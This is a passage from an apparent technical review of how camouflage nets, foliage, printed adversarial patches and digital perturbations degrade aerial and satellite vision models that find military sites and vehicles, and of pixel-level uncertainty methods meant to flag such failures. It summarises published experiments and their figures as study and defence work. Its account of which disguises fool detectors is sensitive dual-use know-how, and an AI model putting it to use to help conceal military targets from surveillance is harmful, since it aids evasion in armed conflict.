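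Ekim and colleagues provide some evidence from real satellite images, although none of the images showed a disguise. They trained a network on nine of the ten land-cover classes in EuroSAT, a public dataset of 27,000 images, and withheld the tenth. They then trained a second classifier, using images labelled as familiar or new, to tell the withheld class from the other nine based on the network's internal activations. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random unfamiliar image above a random familiar one, so 0.5 is guessing. Even with those labels, the classifier scored only 0.63 when the withheld class was highways, compared with 1.00 for seas and lakes. This is probably because a patch with a highway consists mostly of the fields and houses beside it, which resemble images the network was trained on. For a network trained on Western Europe and tested on Eastern Europe, the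 corresponding score was 0.91, so an ordinary change of region was easier to detect than highways that were missing from the training data.

The same disguise can look ordinary in one sensor's images and odd in another's, as with a green net that stands out only in near-infrared light. How odd a patch looks also depends on its surroundings, since a wood at the end of a taxiway is stranger than a wood in a valley. If the network's encoder gives stripes and plain paint nearly the same embedding, a striped truck that looks bizarre to a person will score as ordinary in any detector that uses that embedding.

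Some disguises mainly change an object's surroundings. *Right Regions, Wrong Labels* (Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues, 2026) studies what it calls correlation shift in everyday photographs. In one of its training sets, 95% of the images showed land birds over land or water birds over water, while the test set contained all four combinations of bird and background in equal numbers. The military equivalent might be an aircraft parked in a forest clearing, when the training images included both aircraft and clearings but nearly always showed the aircraft on concrete.

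### The owner's choice of appearance

Weather does not depend on the model, so a developer can estimate how often haze occurs and use that frequency to calculate the model's average error. But the owner of a hangar chooses how it looks, so an average like this is a poor guide to how the model will perform on it.

Let A be the set of feasible appearances. The owner's resources limit it, and so does the building's use, since aircraft still have to get through the doors. Let d(a) be the chance that the model finds a hangar with appearance a, and let c(a) be the cost of producing that appearance, measured on the same scale. The owner then picks

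a* = the a in A that makes d(a) + c(a) smallest.

The numbers below are invented.

| Appearance | Cost | Chance found by first model | After retraining on nets | After retraining on nets and stripes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare hangar | 0 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Striped paint | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Foliage net | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Imitation houses | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

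If chance made the four appearances equally common, the first model would find 41% of the hangars. But the owner chooses the net, with a total of 0.35, and the model finds 25%. After the developer retrains the model on nets, stripes become the owner's best choice, at 0.45. Once the developer retrains it on stripes too, the owner has to build imitation houses, which cost five times as much as the net. The model then finds only 5% of the hangars, so retraining has failed if judged by the share found. But it has raised the owner's total from 0.35 to 0.55, and some owners could not afford the houses.

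Humphreys's 2026 account of the striped trucks describes the same cycle, in which developers retrain their models and the owner repaints. RFE/RL suggested that the cycle might already have begun, since the swirling pattern had appeared after the zebra stripes. A spokesperson for Brave1 said that Russian forces were continuously testing camouflage and his own side was adapting, but gave no details. The second pattern is weak evidence of a cycle, because nobody has shown that a retrained model made the first pattern useless or that the painters were responding to such a model.

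Computer scientists call the study of this kind of behaviour strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models it as a game between Jury, who publishes a classifier, and Contestant, who may then alter an input at a cost. Its opening example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, which parents can exploit by filling the attic with unread books. Contestant picks the altered input with the highest value of f minus cost, where the classifier f gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. Contestant will therefore alter a rejected input if it can be made acceptable at a cost below 2. The owner's minimisation above has the same structure with the sign reversed.

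Jury scores a point for classifying the original input correctly, just as a developer wants the label "hangar" whatever covers the roof. Hardt and colleagues showed how to efficiently train a near-optimal classifier for some cost functions, but the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method is known. They tested the approach on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can easily change the wording, but removing the link to malware defeats the purpose of the message. A model of military sites would presumably also benefit from features that are hard to alter, such as taxiways, shadows and heat.

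An army disguising a hangar usually can't inspect the segmentation model. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust defence, because outsiders can often learn about a classifier from its decisions. An army, for example, learns which of its sites the enemy attacks. But its estimate of the model may be poor. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) examines a Contestant who has to guess the classifier, and warns that a designer who prepares for a perfectly informed opponent can go wrong. An army that guesses badly may choose a disguise that doesn't work. It may also choose one that the developer never tested because it seemed pointless.

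### Can retraining catch up?

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) treat strategic classification as a special case of a wider problem, in which using a model changes the data it is later applied to. D(θ) is the data distribution that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. Each round of retraining finds the parameters with the lowest average loss on the distribution that resulted from deploying the previous model. A model is stable if retraining on its own D(θ) returns the same model.

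They prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point) and if D(θ) responds weakly enough to changes in θ. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never settle. Camouflage probably violates the last one. In the table above, raising the chance of finding a netted hangar from 0.34 to 0.36 would make the owner switch from nets to stripes, a large response to a tiny change in the model. With many owners, each with different costs, the switch would be more gradual. The loss of a deep network is not strongly convex either, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will settle, though it may in practice.

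Two results from 2026 are more optimistic. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that part of the outcome does not depend on the model. Suppose that patches with a certain appearance would be hangars at a rate of 0.6 if the model predicted a probability of 0, and that the rate drops by half of whatever probability the model predicts, because owners abandon an appearance that gives them away. A model that starts by predicting 0 will predict 0.6 after one round of retraining, then 0.3, 0.45 and 0.375, and will eventually settle at 0.4. If the rate dropped by more than the predicted probability, the swings would grow. Hardt shows that a large enough penalty on large predictions still makes retraining settle, though in this example at a value below the true rate. The proof allows the model to change how common each appearance is, but it does not cover cases where owners respond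 to the model by creating an entirely new appearance, such as an odd-looking disguise.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that any rule for continually updating a model will converge to stability if its average loss catches up with that of the best fixed model in hindsight. This holds however the data respond to the model.

Perdomo and colleagues point out, however, that a stable model may not have the lowest possible loss once its effect on the data is counted. For example, a model could be stable even if 60% of hangars were under nets that it cannot tell from trees, because retraining on those images would produce the same model.

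How quickly each side adapts also matters. According to *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021), most earlier work assumed that opponents respond fully as soon as the model changes. If they adapt gradually, a developer can influence which side effectively moves first by choosing how often to update the model. A developer who reacts faster than the opponents effectively moves second. A developer who updates only twice a year, as Schuyler Moore described, commits first, as Jury does, and should train for the disguises that the model is likely to provoke as well as those already photographed.

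### Training on disguised sites

One objection is that this applies only to a badly trained model, because netted hangars are no longer a shift if the training data include them.

Retraining removes the mismatch between the model and the world, but it cannot put back information that the camouflage net has kept out of the image. A model trained on the second column of the hangar table would accurately report 2.4% for a vegetation-like patch, but it would still label the patch as vegetation. The remaining uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning that it comes from ambiguity in the data. Retraining helps more when the net leaves traces, such as a shadow or an edge that is too straight. The invented improvement from 0.25 to 0.75 assumes such traces.

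The training data also have to match how often owners use each disguise. If owners go from netting 60% of their hangars to netting 90%, the true chance that a vegetation-like patch is a hangar rises from 2.4% to 3.5%. The model is then out of date again, even though its training data include many examples of that net. An army that nets its hangars only in wartime could cause such a shift within days.

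Labelled examples are also a biased sample. A collection of netted hangars contains only the ones that an analyst noticed or that someone identified from another source. Moreno-Torres and colleagues discuss a similar problem in credit scoring, where the training data leave out rejected applicants because lenders never find out whether they would have repaid. Hangars that nobody noticed may even be in the training set, labelled "vegetation". Retraining on such a set would teach the model to recognise poorly netted hangars, while making it more confident that well-netted ones are vegetation.

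## What happens to the model's output when a site is disguised?

Since a segmentation model labels every pixel, a successful disguise leaves wrong labels in the mask instead of a gap. An overall score does not show how those errors are arranged. For example, the netted hangar's IoU of 0.24 could mean that the model correctly labeled one solid corner of the building or a dozen scattered pieces.

| Failure | What the mask shows | What a user gets wrong |
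|---|---|---|
| The object vanishes | The class of the surroundings covers the site | Whether anything is there |
| It breaks into fragments | Separate pieces carry the right label | How many objects there are |
| Its label flips | The outline is right but the class is wrong | What the object is |
| The error spreads | Pixels outside the disguise carry wrong labels | What stands nearby |

An object's surroundings can affect whether its outline shows in the mask. If a model labels a netted building in a forest "vegetation", the building disappears into the area labelled as trees. On a concrete apron, the same label produces a sharp-cornered rectangle of vegetation, which may make a person suspicious even though every pixel of the building is mislabelled.

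Errors can spread because the network also uses each patch's surroundings, so a changed roof may alter the label of the taxiway beside it.

### Right outline, wrong label

Achara and colleagues, who studied correlation shift with pictures of birds, measured label flips separately from other errors. Their masks have three classes: land bird, water bird and background. Each true bird pixel is either correct, flipped to the other kind of bird, or missed as background, so that

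correct + flip + miss = 1.

They trained the same networks on the biased set described earlier, in which 95% of the birds appear over their usual background, and on a balanced set of the same size (about 2,460 images).

Training on the biased set roughly doubled the flips but had little effect on the misses. Across two networks and four training methods, the share of bird pixels given the wrong bird's label rose from 3.6–6.1% to 10.0–12.6%, while the share labelled as background rose only from 2.2–3.7% to 2.7–4.5%. Most of the extra errors were therefore on birds that the model detected but mislabelled. Half of the test images kept the usual pairing of bird and background, so these averages probably understate the error rate where the background was misleading.

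Some flips affected only part of a bird, leaving both labels on one animal. The same kind of error appeared in photographs of cats and dogs, where a model trained on dogs that were mostly outdoors labelled some indoor dogs as cats.

Two of the training methods were meant to reduce this dependence, one by giving more weight to the groups with the highest error and the other by mixing up the backgrounds. Neither helped much. With one network, both methods lowered flips from 12.6% to 11.7%. With the other network, flips stayed at 10.0% under one method and rose to 11.5% under the other.

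The study is relevant because the labels could change while the birds stayed the same, although none of its images came from a satellite or showed camouflage. Surrounding a military building with the car parks and loading bays of a warehouse might change its label in the same way, if the model has separate classes for military buildings and warehouses. If the model labels both as "building", the mask is correct and the mistake happens later, when somebody interprets it.

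### Military vehicles under foliage and nets

Ordinary camouflage can also cause a model to misidentify objects, at least at close range. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of uncamouflaged military vehicles in 15 classes. They tested it on 303 photographs of vehicles under foliage, netting or multispectral covers. The test photographs came from public websites and included only seven of the 15 classes, because the team had no camouflaged images of the others.

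This study tested detection instead of segmentation. Most of the photographs were close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle remained clearly visible. The model rarely had trouble finding the vehicle, but it had trouble identifying the class, because six of the seven classes have similar features, such as a turret, a barrel and tracks, and the covers hid the details that distinguish them.

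The table compares a detector trained only on plain vehicles with two others whose training images included artificial changes. The score is mean average precision (mAP), on a scale from 0 to 100, and is higher when a detector predicts the correct class and draws a closely fitting box.

| Test images | Number | Plain vehicles only | Black bars added | AI-edited camouflage added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
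| No camouflage | 190 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Foliage | 93 | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 141 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Multispectral | 69 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |
| All camouflaged | 303 | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 |

(The last row is not an average of the three above it, because mAP ranks the detections from a whole set of images together.)

Camouflage lowered the score by 29.8 points. Foliage and nets lowered it most. Stein and colleagues attribute this to foliage and nets breaking up the vehicle's silhouette, while multispectral covers mainly change its surface texture. But the multispectral images showed only four classes of vehicle, so the type of camouflage may not explain the whole difference. The test is also weak evidence of how well multispectral covers work against the thermal and radar sensors they are designed for.

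The team created the edited images by giving photographs of plain vehicles to Qwen Image Edit, a generative model that edits pictures from written instructions. They asked it to add camouflage without changing the vehicle or the scene, then discarded results with errors, such as a gun barrel that had grown or disappeared. A training mix with 25% edited images worked best, recovering 13.1 of the 29.8 points without lowering the score on plain vehicles.

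Realistic camouflage accounts for only part of this gain. Drawing black bars across the training images recovered 5.8 points, presumably because the detector learned to detect partly hidden vehicles. Training on images from a second editing model, Flux.2 Dev, did slightly worse than the bars, at 61.4. Stein and colleagues found its images less faithful to the requested camouflage.

The edited images did not help with multispectral covers, probably because the editing model had seen few of them. Training that model further on 14 pairs of images, each showing a vehicle with and without a multispectral cover, raised the detector's score on those covers to 76.5. Using edited images for half of the detector's training mix raised it to 79.8, but the score on all camouflaged images fell to 64.9, so preparing for one cover can evidently make a detector worse at handling others.

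Each score is the average of three training runs of one type of detector. Some of the smaller differences, including the apparent loss on multispectral covers, could be due to chance.

The balance between finding an object and naming it may be different in satellite images. A netted vehicle that fills a photograph still shows its wheels and gun, but in a satellite image it may span only a few pixels, so the model could miss it entirely. Editing images to add camouflage might still be useful for training a segmentation model, since drawing a net over a hangar leaves the hangar in the same place and the developer could reuse the original mask. Stein and colleagues did not test this.

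### Aircraft with computed patterns

A camouflage net hides an object from both people and software. An adversarial patch is a pattern computed to make a vision model err when placed in the scene, and it may cover very little of the object. Anything placed on an aircraft hides part of it, so a fair test of a patch also needs a meaningless control pattern of the same size.

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, ran an early test of this kind on overhead images. They knew of no earlier attack designed to hide objects in aerial imagery. They digitally pasted the patterns onto aircraft in images from Google Earth and satellites, and used 850 images to test YOLOv2, already an older detector at the time.

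Average precision here treats the detector's results on unaltered images as the truth, so a score of 100 means that the patch changed nothing. The score was 94.0 with a small patch of random noise on each aircraft and 37.8 with a computed patch of the same size. A larger computed patch lowered it to 5.6, but random noise of that size lowered it to 52.3, so about half of the loss came from covering the aircraft.

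Computed patterns placed beside the aircraft also lowered the detector's average precision, which was 83.3 with these patterns and 99.0 with noise, although neither covered the aircraft. Errors in segmentation can likewise spread from an object's surroundings to the object itself.

Adhikari and colleagues concluded that patches were a realistic alternative to traditional camouflage. They had not put one on a real aircraft, but expected a similar effect because their method simulated changes in recording conditions.

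### The desert trials

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, tested that expectation with printed patterns and a Jeep in the Californian desert. In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used a drone to film the Jeep from heights of up to 400 feet (about 120 m), with patterns attached to the Jeep or lying along its route. They ran four versions of a common detector on the colour video. Three had extra training on overhead images, from satellites at 0.3 m per pixel, from aircraft and from a low-flying drone.

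The patterns worked when the team pasted them into image files. On the aircraft images, a random pattern lowered mAP from 45 to 27, and a computed one of the same size lowered it to 0. On the drone images, a random pattern left mAP at 71, while a computed one lowered it to 2. When the team printed the patterns, it found no frame in which one had the intended effect of producing false detections on the pattern itself and suppressing real ones nearby.

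A printing mistake alone does not explain this result, because close-up phone photographs of the printed patterns did produce false detections. So did a pattern pasted into a desert image. Hartnett and colleagues suspect scale was the cause. In one digital example, shrinking either the pattern or the image by about 10% removed the effect.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a second RAND publication, by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, gives a milder account of what appear to be the same trials. It reports that the patterns disturbed the detectors' boxes from heights of up to about 100 feet (30 m). In its example, the detector split the Jeep into two objects, much as a segmentation mask might break into fragments. The accounts may differ because a split box would not count as a pattern working as intended. Both report that the patterns failed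 from higher up.

The trials were an undemanding test for both the attacker and the defender. Hartnett and colleagues tried only one kind of attack and judged the printed patterns by inspecting frames instead of calculating a score. Their satellite-trained detector was also weak, with an mAP of 5 on its own test images, compared with about 22 for the baseline model that the dataset's publishers released.

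### Printed patterns on cars

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report more success with printed patterns. They trained YOLOv3, a later version of the detector in the 2020 aircraft study, to find cars in overhead photographs, then attacked it. In image files, computed patterns lowered mAP from 56.2 to between 6.0 and 10.9, depending on their arrangement. Random patterns lowered it to between 20.0 and 39.7.

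The printed test used colour video of three cars, filmed from about 40 m and 60 m. With the patterns in place, the detector's average score for the presence of an object fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal value. The arrangement that worked best in the image files did not work best in print.

Woo and Lee see this as evidence that aerial detectors are vulnerable in practice, but their figures leave some doubt about how vulnerable. They report no control for the printed patterns, such as a plain sheet of paper, which would also have hidden part of a car or changed its surroundings. They also report average scores instead of the share of cars that the detector missed. A fall to 0.75 of the normal score might leave every car detected, while a fall to 0.20 probably would not. Their table of printed results cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, who had tested printed patterns on and near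 cars from overhead, so it is unclear how much of this evidence is new.

### What a decal does to a mask

Most of this research is on detectors, but Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) also attacked segmentation models in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*. They placed computed decals on vehicles in a simulated city and rendered colour images from a drone's viewpoint. The test set contained 2,534 views of three vehicles from heights of 19 to 63 m.

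An attack counted as successful if the model found the vehicle with an IoU of at least 0.5 without the decal and the IoU fell below 0.5 with it. The control was an ordinary design of the same size. The table gives success rates for six networks. The computed decal's rate is an average over three separately computed versions.

| Network | Computed decal | Ordinary decal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | 77.5% | 17.3% |
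| FCN-R50 | 21.3% | 1.2% |
| SegFormer-B0 | 14.7% | 0.1% |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| SegFormer-B2 | 1.7% | 0.0% |

The results differ far more between networks than between most attacks. Shrestha and colleagues computed the decals using SegFormer-B0, but two other networks did worse against them. DeepLabv3 detected an anomalous share of the vehicles even without a decal, so its result may not be typical. SegFormer-B2, a larger relative of the model under attack, was almost unaffected. A result for one network is therefore weak evidence about another, even within the same family.

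Shrestha and colleagues illustrate three successful attacks. In each, the vehicle's area in the mask shrinks, and in two it also breaks into disconnected pieces. The error is mostly local. On SegFormer-B0, the decal removed 11.1% of the visible vehicle pixels beneath it and only 1.9% elsewhere, much like covering part of the roof.

The effect spread much further when the team computed a new pattern for each image. On 24 test images, these patterns removed an average of 47.0% of the vehicle pixels they did not cover, compared with 6.5% for a general-purpose pattern with the same freedom of colour and detail. The network can therefore make large errors through context, but a pattern that has to work on every vehicle from every height rarely causes them. Per-image patterns are an upper bound, not a practical attack, because nobody can print a new decal for each photograph. A building falls between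 the two cases because it stays in place while the lighting, season and viewing angle change.

A decal can also improve a mask. SegFormer-B0 missed much of a box truck's large, featureless body. A plain grey square on the roof raised the IoU in 96% of the views in which the model had found the truck, and the ordinary decal raised it in 98%. The extra detail apparently made the truck look more like a vehicle. Adding a random pattern to a plain roof could similarly make the roof easier to recognise.

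The computed decals quickly became less effective with distance. In views from almost directly overhead, they succeeded against SegFormer-B0 in 69.1% of cases at 19–30 m but in 3.6% at 50–63 m. At 60 m, each pixel of the simulated camera covers about 8 cm of ground, compared with 30 cm in the sharpest panchromatic satellite images discussed earlier.

Shrestha and colleagues also printed the decals and photographed them on die-cast model vehicles, at distances scaled to match the simulated heights. For this part they scored a detector's boxes instead of masks. None of the 21 attacks within the simulated range of heights succeeded. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in 21 independent trials is (1 − p)^21. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives an upper bound of

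p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133.

The simulated rate for comparable views was 0.121, just below the bound. The printed decals may have failed because of the printing, or the sample may have been too small to include a success. One attack succeeded at a closer distance, outside the range the team had simulated.

### Errors that spread between dates

Comparing a new image with an old one can expose a camouflage net, and software can do the comparison. Semantic change detection models take two images of the same place and map where the land cover changed and what class it was before and after. Yu, Xu and Ghamisi (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Remote Sensing Semantic Change Detection*, attacked six such models on four sets of colour images at resolutions from 0.1 m to 30 m.

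The test was entirely digital. The attacker knew everything about the model and could change each pixel value by at most 2 steps on a scale of 255. No net or paint could reproduce such changes, so the results are a worst case for the software, not an estimate of what camouflage would do.

The main score counts a changed pixel as correct only if the model detects the change and names the class correctly. Averaged over the four datasets, it fell from 61.5–76.0 to 8.0–11.3 out of 100, depending on the model. The score for locating changes, whatever their class, fell much less, from 71.4–81.0 to 52.3–60.9. As with the birds, the model still found much of the outline but gave it the wrong label. Someone using such a map might still see that something had changed at an airfield but find a new building labelled as a field.

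Altering one image also worsened the results for the other. When Yu and colleagues changed only the earlier image, the score for the later date fell by 30–59% of its original value, depending on the model. When they changed only the later image, the score for the earlier date fell by 25–58%. The map for an authentic archive image can therefore still be wrong if the model processes that image together with a deceptive one. It is unknown whether a real disguise in the new image could have the same effect. Segmenting the old image separately as well would be one way to avoid the problem.

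Attacks computed for one model worked considerably less well on others, so an attacker who does not know which model is in use would do less damage than these scores suggest.

### Is the threat overstated?

Zhang and colleagues argue that patterns designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. An attacker who can alter image files must already be inside the defender's network, where they could do more damage in other ways. An attacker outside the network has to change the scene itself, usually without knowing the model, the viewing angle or the scale of the image. Cheaper methods, such as ordinary concealment, may work better. The defender can also compare results from several sensors and run models at several image scales.

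Zhang and colleagues' own experiment weakens the point about the attacker's knowledge, because keeping the model secret gave little protection. They attacked a simple classifier of small everyday photographs that was right 73% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 8% when the attacker knew everything about it and to 18% when the attacker knew neither its training data nor its design. Guessing among the dataset's ten classes would score 10%. However, the attacks were digital, and they warn that results will vary between models.

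Scale is a stronger objection. They estimate that patterns would have to be at least the size of football fields to affect a distant sensor, which rules out vehicles and leaves only "relatively stationary or semipermanent high-value targets". Military installations fit that description. An American football field covers about 1.3 acres, while Boeing's disguised Plant 2 covered nearly 25. Pattern size is therefore much less of an obstacle for a factory than for a Jeep, though the pattern would still have to work through haze and changing light.

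Zhang and colleagues also calculate that even if an attack succeeded in 99% of frames, a model processing video at 30 frames a second would still identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This assumes that the failures are spread evenly, but consecutive frames look alike, so a pattern that works in one will often work in the next. More importantly, the calculation is for video, whereas a satellite may photograph a site once a day. At that rate, a 1% failure rate would lead to a correct identification about every 100 days.

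A radar study provides some support for RAND's view. Zhang and colleagues simulated reflectors on vehicles in SAR images, where the reflectors appear as bright spots, and a detector's mAP fell from 57 to 32. Reflectors scattered at random over the scene had no effect. After retraining on images with reflectors, the detector scored 56. The reflectors would also draw attention to the place they were meant to protect. The simulated reflectors were small, and Zhang and colleagues expect that large enough ones could hide a scene completely.

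The two sides disagree mainly about how people use the software. Adhikari and colleagues assume that an analyst sees only what the detector has flagged. In that case, a conspicuous pattern is no disadvantage as long as the detector misses the aircraft. But if people also check a sample of the images the detector didn't flag, a bright pattern disguises an aircraft less well than a net does. A conspicuous pattern would also be a disadvantage if software could detect it.

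For vehicles seen from satellites, the evidence favours RAND's view. The printed patterns in the desert failed at heights far below any satellite, and the simulated decals had lost most of their effect by 60 m. Woo and Lee's results are the main evidence against it, but they also come from heights of 60 m or less and lack a printed control. There is too little evidence to judge installations, because none of these teams put a pattern on a building.

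Ordinary camouflage deserves more attention from developers at present. Foliage and nets lowered a detector's mAP by about 30 points, and the people using them did not need to compute a pattern or know which model was in use. Unlike a computed pattern, a net does not depend on fine detail that disappears with distance. Lower resolution may even make a net more effective, because fewer traces of the object remain visible.

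### A missing test set

A direct test would use overhead images of airfields, depots and missile sites before and after their owners disguised them, with a mask that gives the true class of every pixel. None of the experiments above used such a dataset, and it is unclear whether a public one exists. The closest substitutes each lack something essential:

- The camouflaged vehicles of Stein and colleagues are real, but the photographs are mostly close-ups from the ground and the labels are boxes.
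- The simulated city of Shrestha and colleagues has a mask for every vehicle, but the targets are ten civilian vehicles with decals instead of nets.
- The change-detection datasets have pixel labels for real places at two dates, but they cover ordinary urban land, cropland and dryland.

Such a dataset would be difficult to build. Stein and colleagues could not find multispectral covers for three of their seven vehicle classes, and they describe military datasets in general as small, sensitive and hard to expand. Installations are also hard to label because an annotator who sees only the disguised image cannot outline a hangar under a good net. The annotator needs an earlier image or another reliable source, and must confirm that the building did not change in the meantime.

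Researchers could avoid both problems by building a mock site, photographing it from above and then covering it in stages. The mask would be exact, and nobody would have to reveal a real installation. Editing nets into existing satellite images would be much cheaper and could provide plenty of training data, but it would be a weaker test because the score would depend on how realistically the editing model draws a net seen from above, including its shadow and its appearance in near-infrared light.

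## How can doubt be computed from the model's own predictions?

The mask keeps only the most likely class at each pixel, but a program can use the probabilities of all the classes to make a second map that scores the model's doubt. Running several versions of the model on the same image takes more computation, but it also measures how much they disagree. Unlike distances between embeddings, these scores depend entirely on the model's final outputs, so they stay low if a disguise leaves those outputs looking normal.

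### Ambiguity and missing knowledge

Aleatoric uncertainty is ambiguity in the data, such as a pixel on the edge of a roof that is half building and half grass, and training on more images does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, so suitable training images reduce it. A bomber with tyres on its wings causes it in a model trained only on bare aircraft. An operator can respond to aleatoric uncertainty by getting a sharper image or using another sensor, but epistemic uncertainty calls for more labelled examples.

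A netted hangar can involve both epistemic and aleatoric doubt. In the invented set of 100,000 patches, the model predicts a 0.04% chance of a hangar when the true chance is 2.4%. Retraining would close this epistemic gap, leaving only aleatoric doubt if the net leaves no trace in the image.

### Three scores for a pixel

The simplest score for a pixel with class probabilities p_1 to p_K is one minus the top probability:

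u = 1 − max(p_1, …, p_K).

Entropy also takes account of how the rest of the probability is spread:

H(p) = −(p_1 log₂ p_1 + … + p_K log₂ p_K).

Entropy in this form is measured in bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability and log₂ K when all K classes are equally likely. The pixel on the bare hangar roof, with probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, scores 0.16 on the first measure and has an entropy of 0.76 bits, where the maximum for three classes is 1.58.

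Mutual information requires several models, called the members of an ensemble. Let q_m be the list of probabilities from member m, and q̄ the average of all M lists. Then

MI = H(q̄) − (H(q_1) + … + H(q_M)) / M.

The total entropy H(q̄) is therefore the sum of the members' average entropy and their mutual information, which is zero when all members give the same probabilities. *ValUES* (Kahl, Lüth and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual interpretation, in which the average entropy represents aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information represents epistemic uncertainty.

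The invented example below has two members and two classes, vegetation and building. Each pair of probabilities lists vegetation first. Entropies and mutual information are in bits.

| Pixel | Member 1 | Member 2 | One minus top probability | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge of a roof | 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Striped roof | 99/1 | 1/99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
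| Netted hangar | 99/1 | 99/1 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The members' average prediction is 50/50 for both the roof edge and the striped roof, so the first measure and total entropy are the same for both. Mutual information is higher for the striped roof because each member is almost certain of its prediction there, but the members predict opposite classes.

None of the scores flags the netted hangar. Both members learned from similar images that this appearance means vegetation, so they make the same mistake with the same confidence. A threshold low enough to flag the hangar would also flag real woodland. Retraining on nets would help little, because even the correct hangar probability of 2.4% gives an entropy of only 0.16 bits.

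### Several predictions from one image

Monte Carlo dropout obtains several predictions from one trained network. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during training, which discourages the network from relying too heavily on any one of them. Developers normally disable it after training. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, run the network on the same image T times with different units off, average the T sets of probabilities and compute the uncertainty scores. This requires only one training run, but ten predictions take about ten times as long as one.

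To build a deep ensemble, a developer trains M networks separately from different random starting values. Every image is then run through all of them, so training and use both take about M times as much computation as they would for one network. A sub-ensemble saves time by sharing one encoder among several decoders. But if that encoder gives a netted hangar the same embeddings as a patch of forest, the decoders can disagree about the hangar only as much as they disagree about the forest.

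Test-time augmentation runs a single network on altered copies of the image. The program flips or rescales the copies, segments each one, realigns the results and averages them. The amount of computation grows with the number of copies.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network produces its uncertainty score in a single run. For each class k it outputs an amount of evidence e_k, which cannot be negative. The program then calculates

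α_k = e_k + 1, S = α_1 + … + α_K, p_k = α_k / S and u = K / S.

The α values define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible set of class probabilities is. More evidence makes the distribution narrower and lowers u. With two classes, both probabilities are 0.5 whether there is no evidence or 49 units for each class, but u is 1 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. The network can therefore distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence. A netted hangar with 98 units of evidence for vegetation and none for building would still go unflagged, because its vegetation probability would be 0.99 and its u would be 0.02.

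Gawlikowski, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *An Advanced Dirichlet Prior Network for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Remote Sensing*, adapted a related design for classifying aerial and satellite images. It sets α_k = exp(s_k), where s_k is the ordinary class score. The total α therefore depends on the overall level of the scores, which softmax discards. For example, scores of 3, 1 and 0 give a total of about 24 and scores of −7, −9 and −10 give about 0.001, but softmax turns both sets into the same probabilities.

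Ordinary training does not give this total a reliable meaning. Gawlikowski and colleagues therefore train the network on familiar images with normal labels and on unfamiliar images, for which it should produce equal probabilities and a very small total. They warn that earlier networks of this type could fail to distinguish ambiguous images from unfamiliar ones, especially in remote sensing, where many classes look alike. They add a term to the training objective that is meant to separate the two.

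Needing only a single run helps anyone processing large areas, but the developer has to find suitable unfamiliar images. Gawlikowski and colleagues argue that these need not resemble the ones the network will process later. That is a strong assumption for disguised sites, because Fang and colleagues proved that no detector can learn to handle every kind of unfamiliar image.

### Drawing whole masks

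The scores above treat each pixel separately, although doubt about a building usually affects the whole building. If a program sampled a class for each pixel independently, a roof with 50/50 probabilities would come out speckled. The stochastic segmentation network (SSN) of Monteiro, Le Folgoc and colleagues (2020) instead samples whole masks, in which neighbouring pixels can change together.

It does this in four steps:

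1. The network outputs an average score for every class at every pixel, along with numbers that describe how the scores vary together.
2. The program draws a complete set of scores from the resulting normal distribution.
3. Softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the program takes the top class at each pixel to form a mask.
4. The program repeats the draw, without running the network again, and measures how much the masks differ.

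The main difficulty is the size of the covariance matrix Σ, which records how every score varies with every other. The invented tile has 40,000 pixels, so three classes give 120,000 scores and a matrix of 14.4 billion entries. Monteiro and colleagues use the approximation

Σ = PPᵀ + D,

where D has entries only on its diagonal and P has a small number of columns. With ten columns, P and D need only 1.32 million numbers for the tile.

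They illustrate the benefit on a line of 21 pixels with two equally likely masks. The masks differ only in the middle seven pixels, which are all on in one mask and all off in the other. A model with independent noise learned which pixels were uncertain but gave a correct mask a probability of only about 0.8%, roughly what seven coin tosses would give. The SSN reached about 39%, where the ideal is 50%. (These percentages convert the log-likelihoods of −4.87 and −0.93 that Monteiro and colleagues report.)

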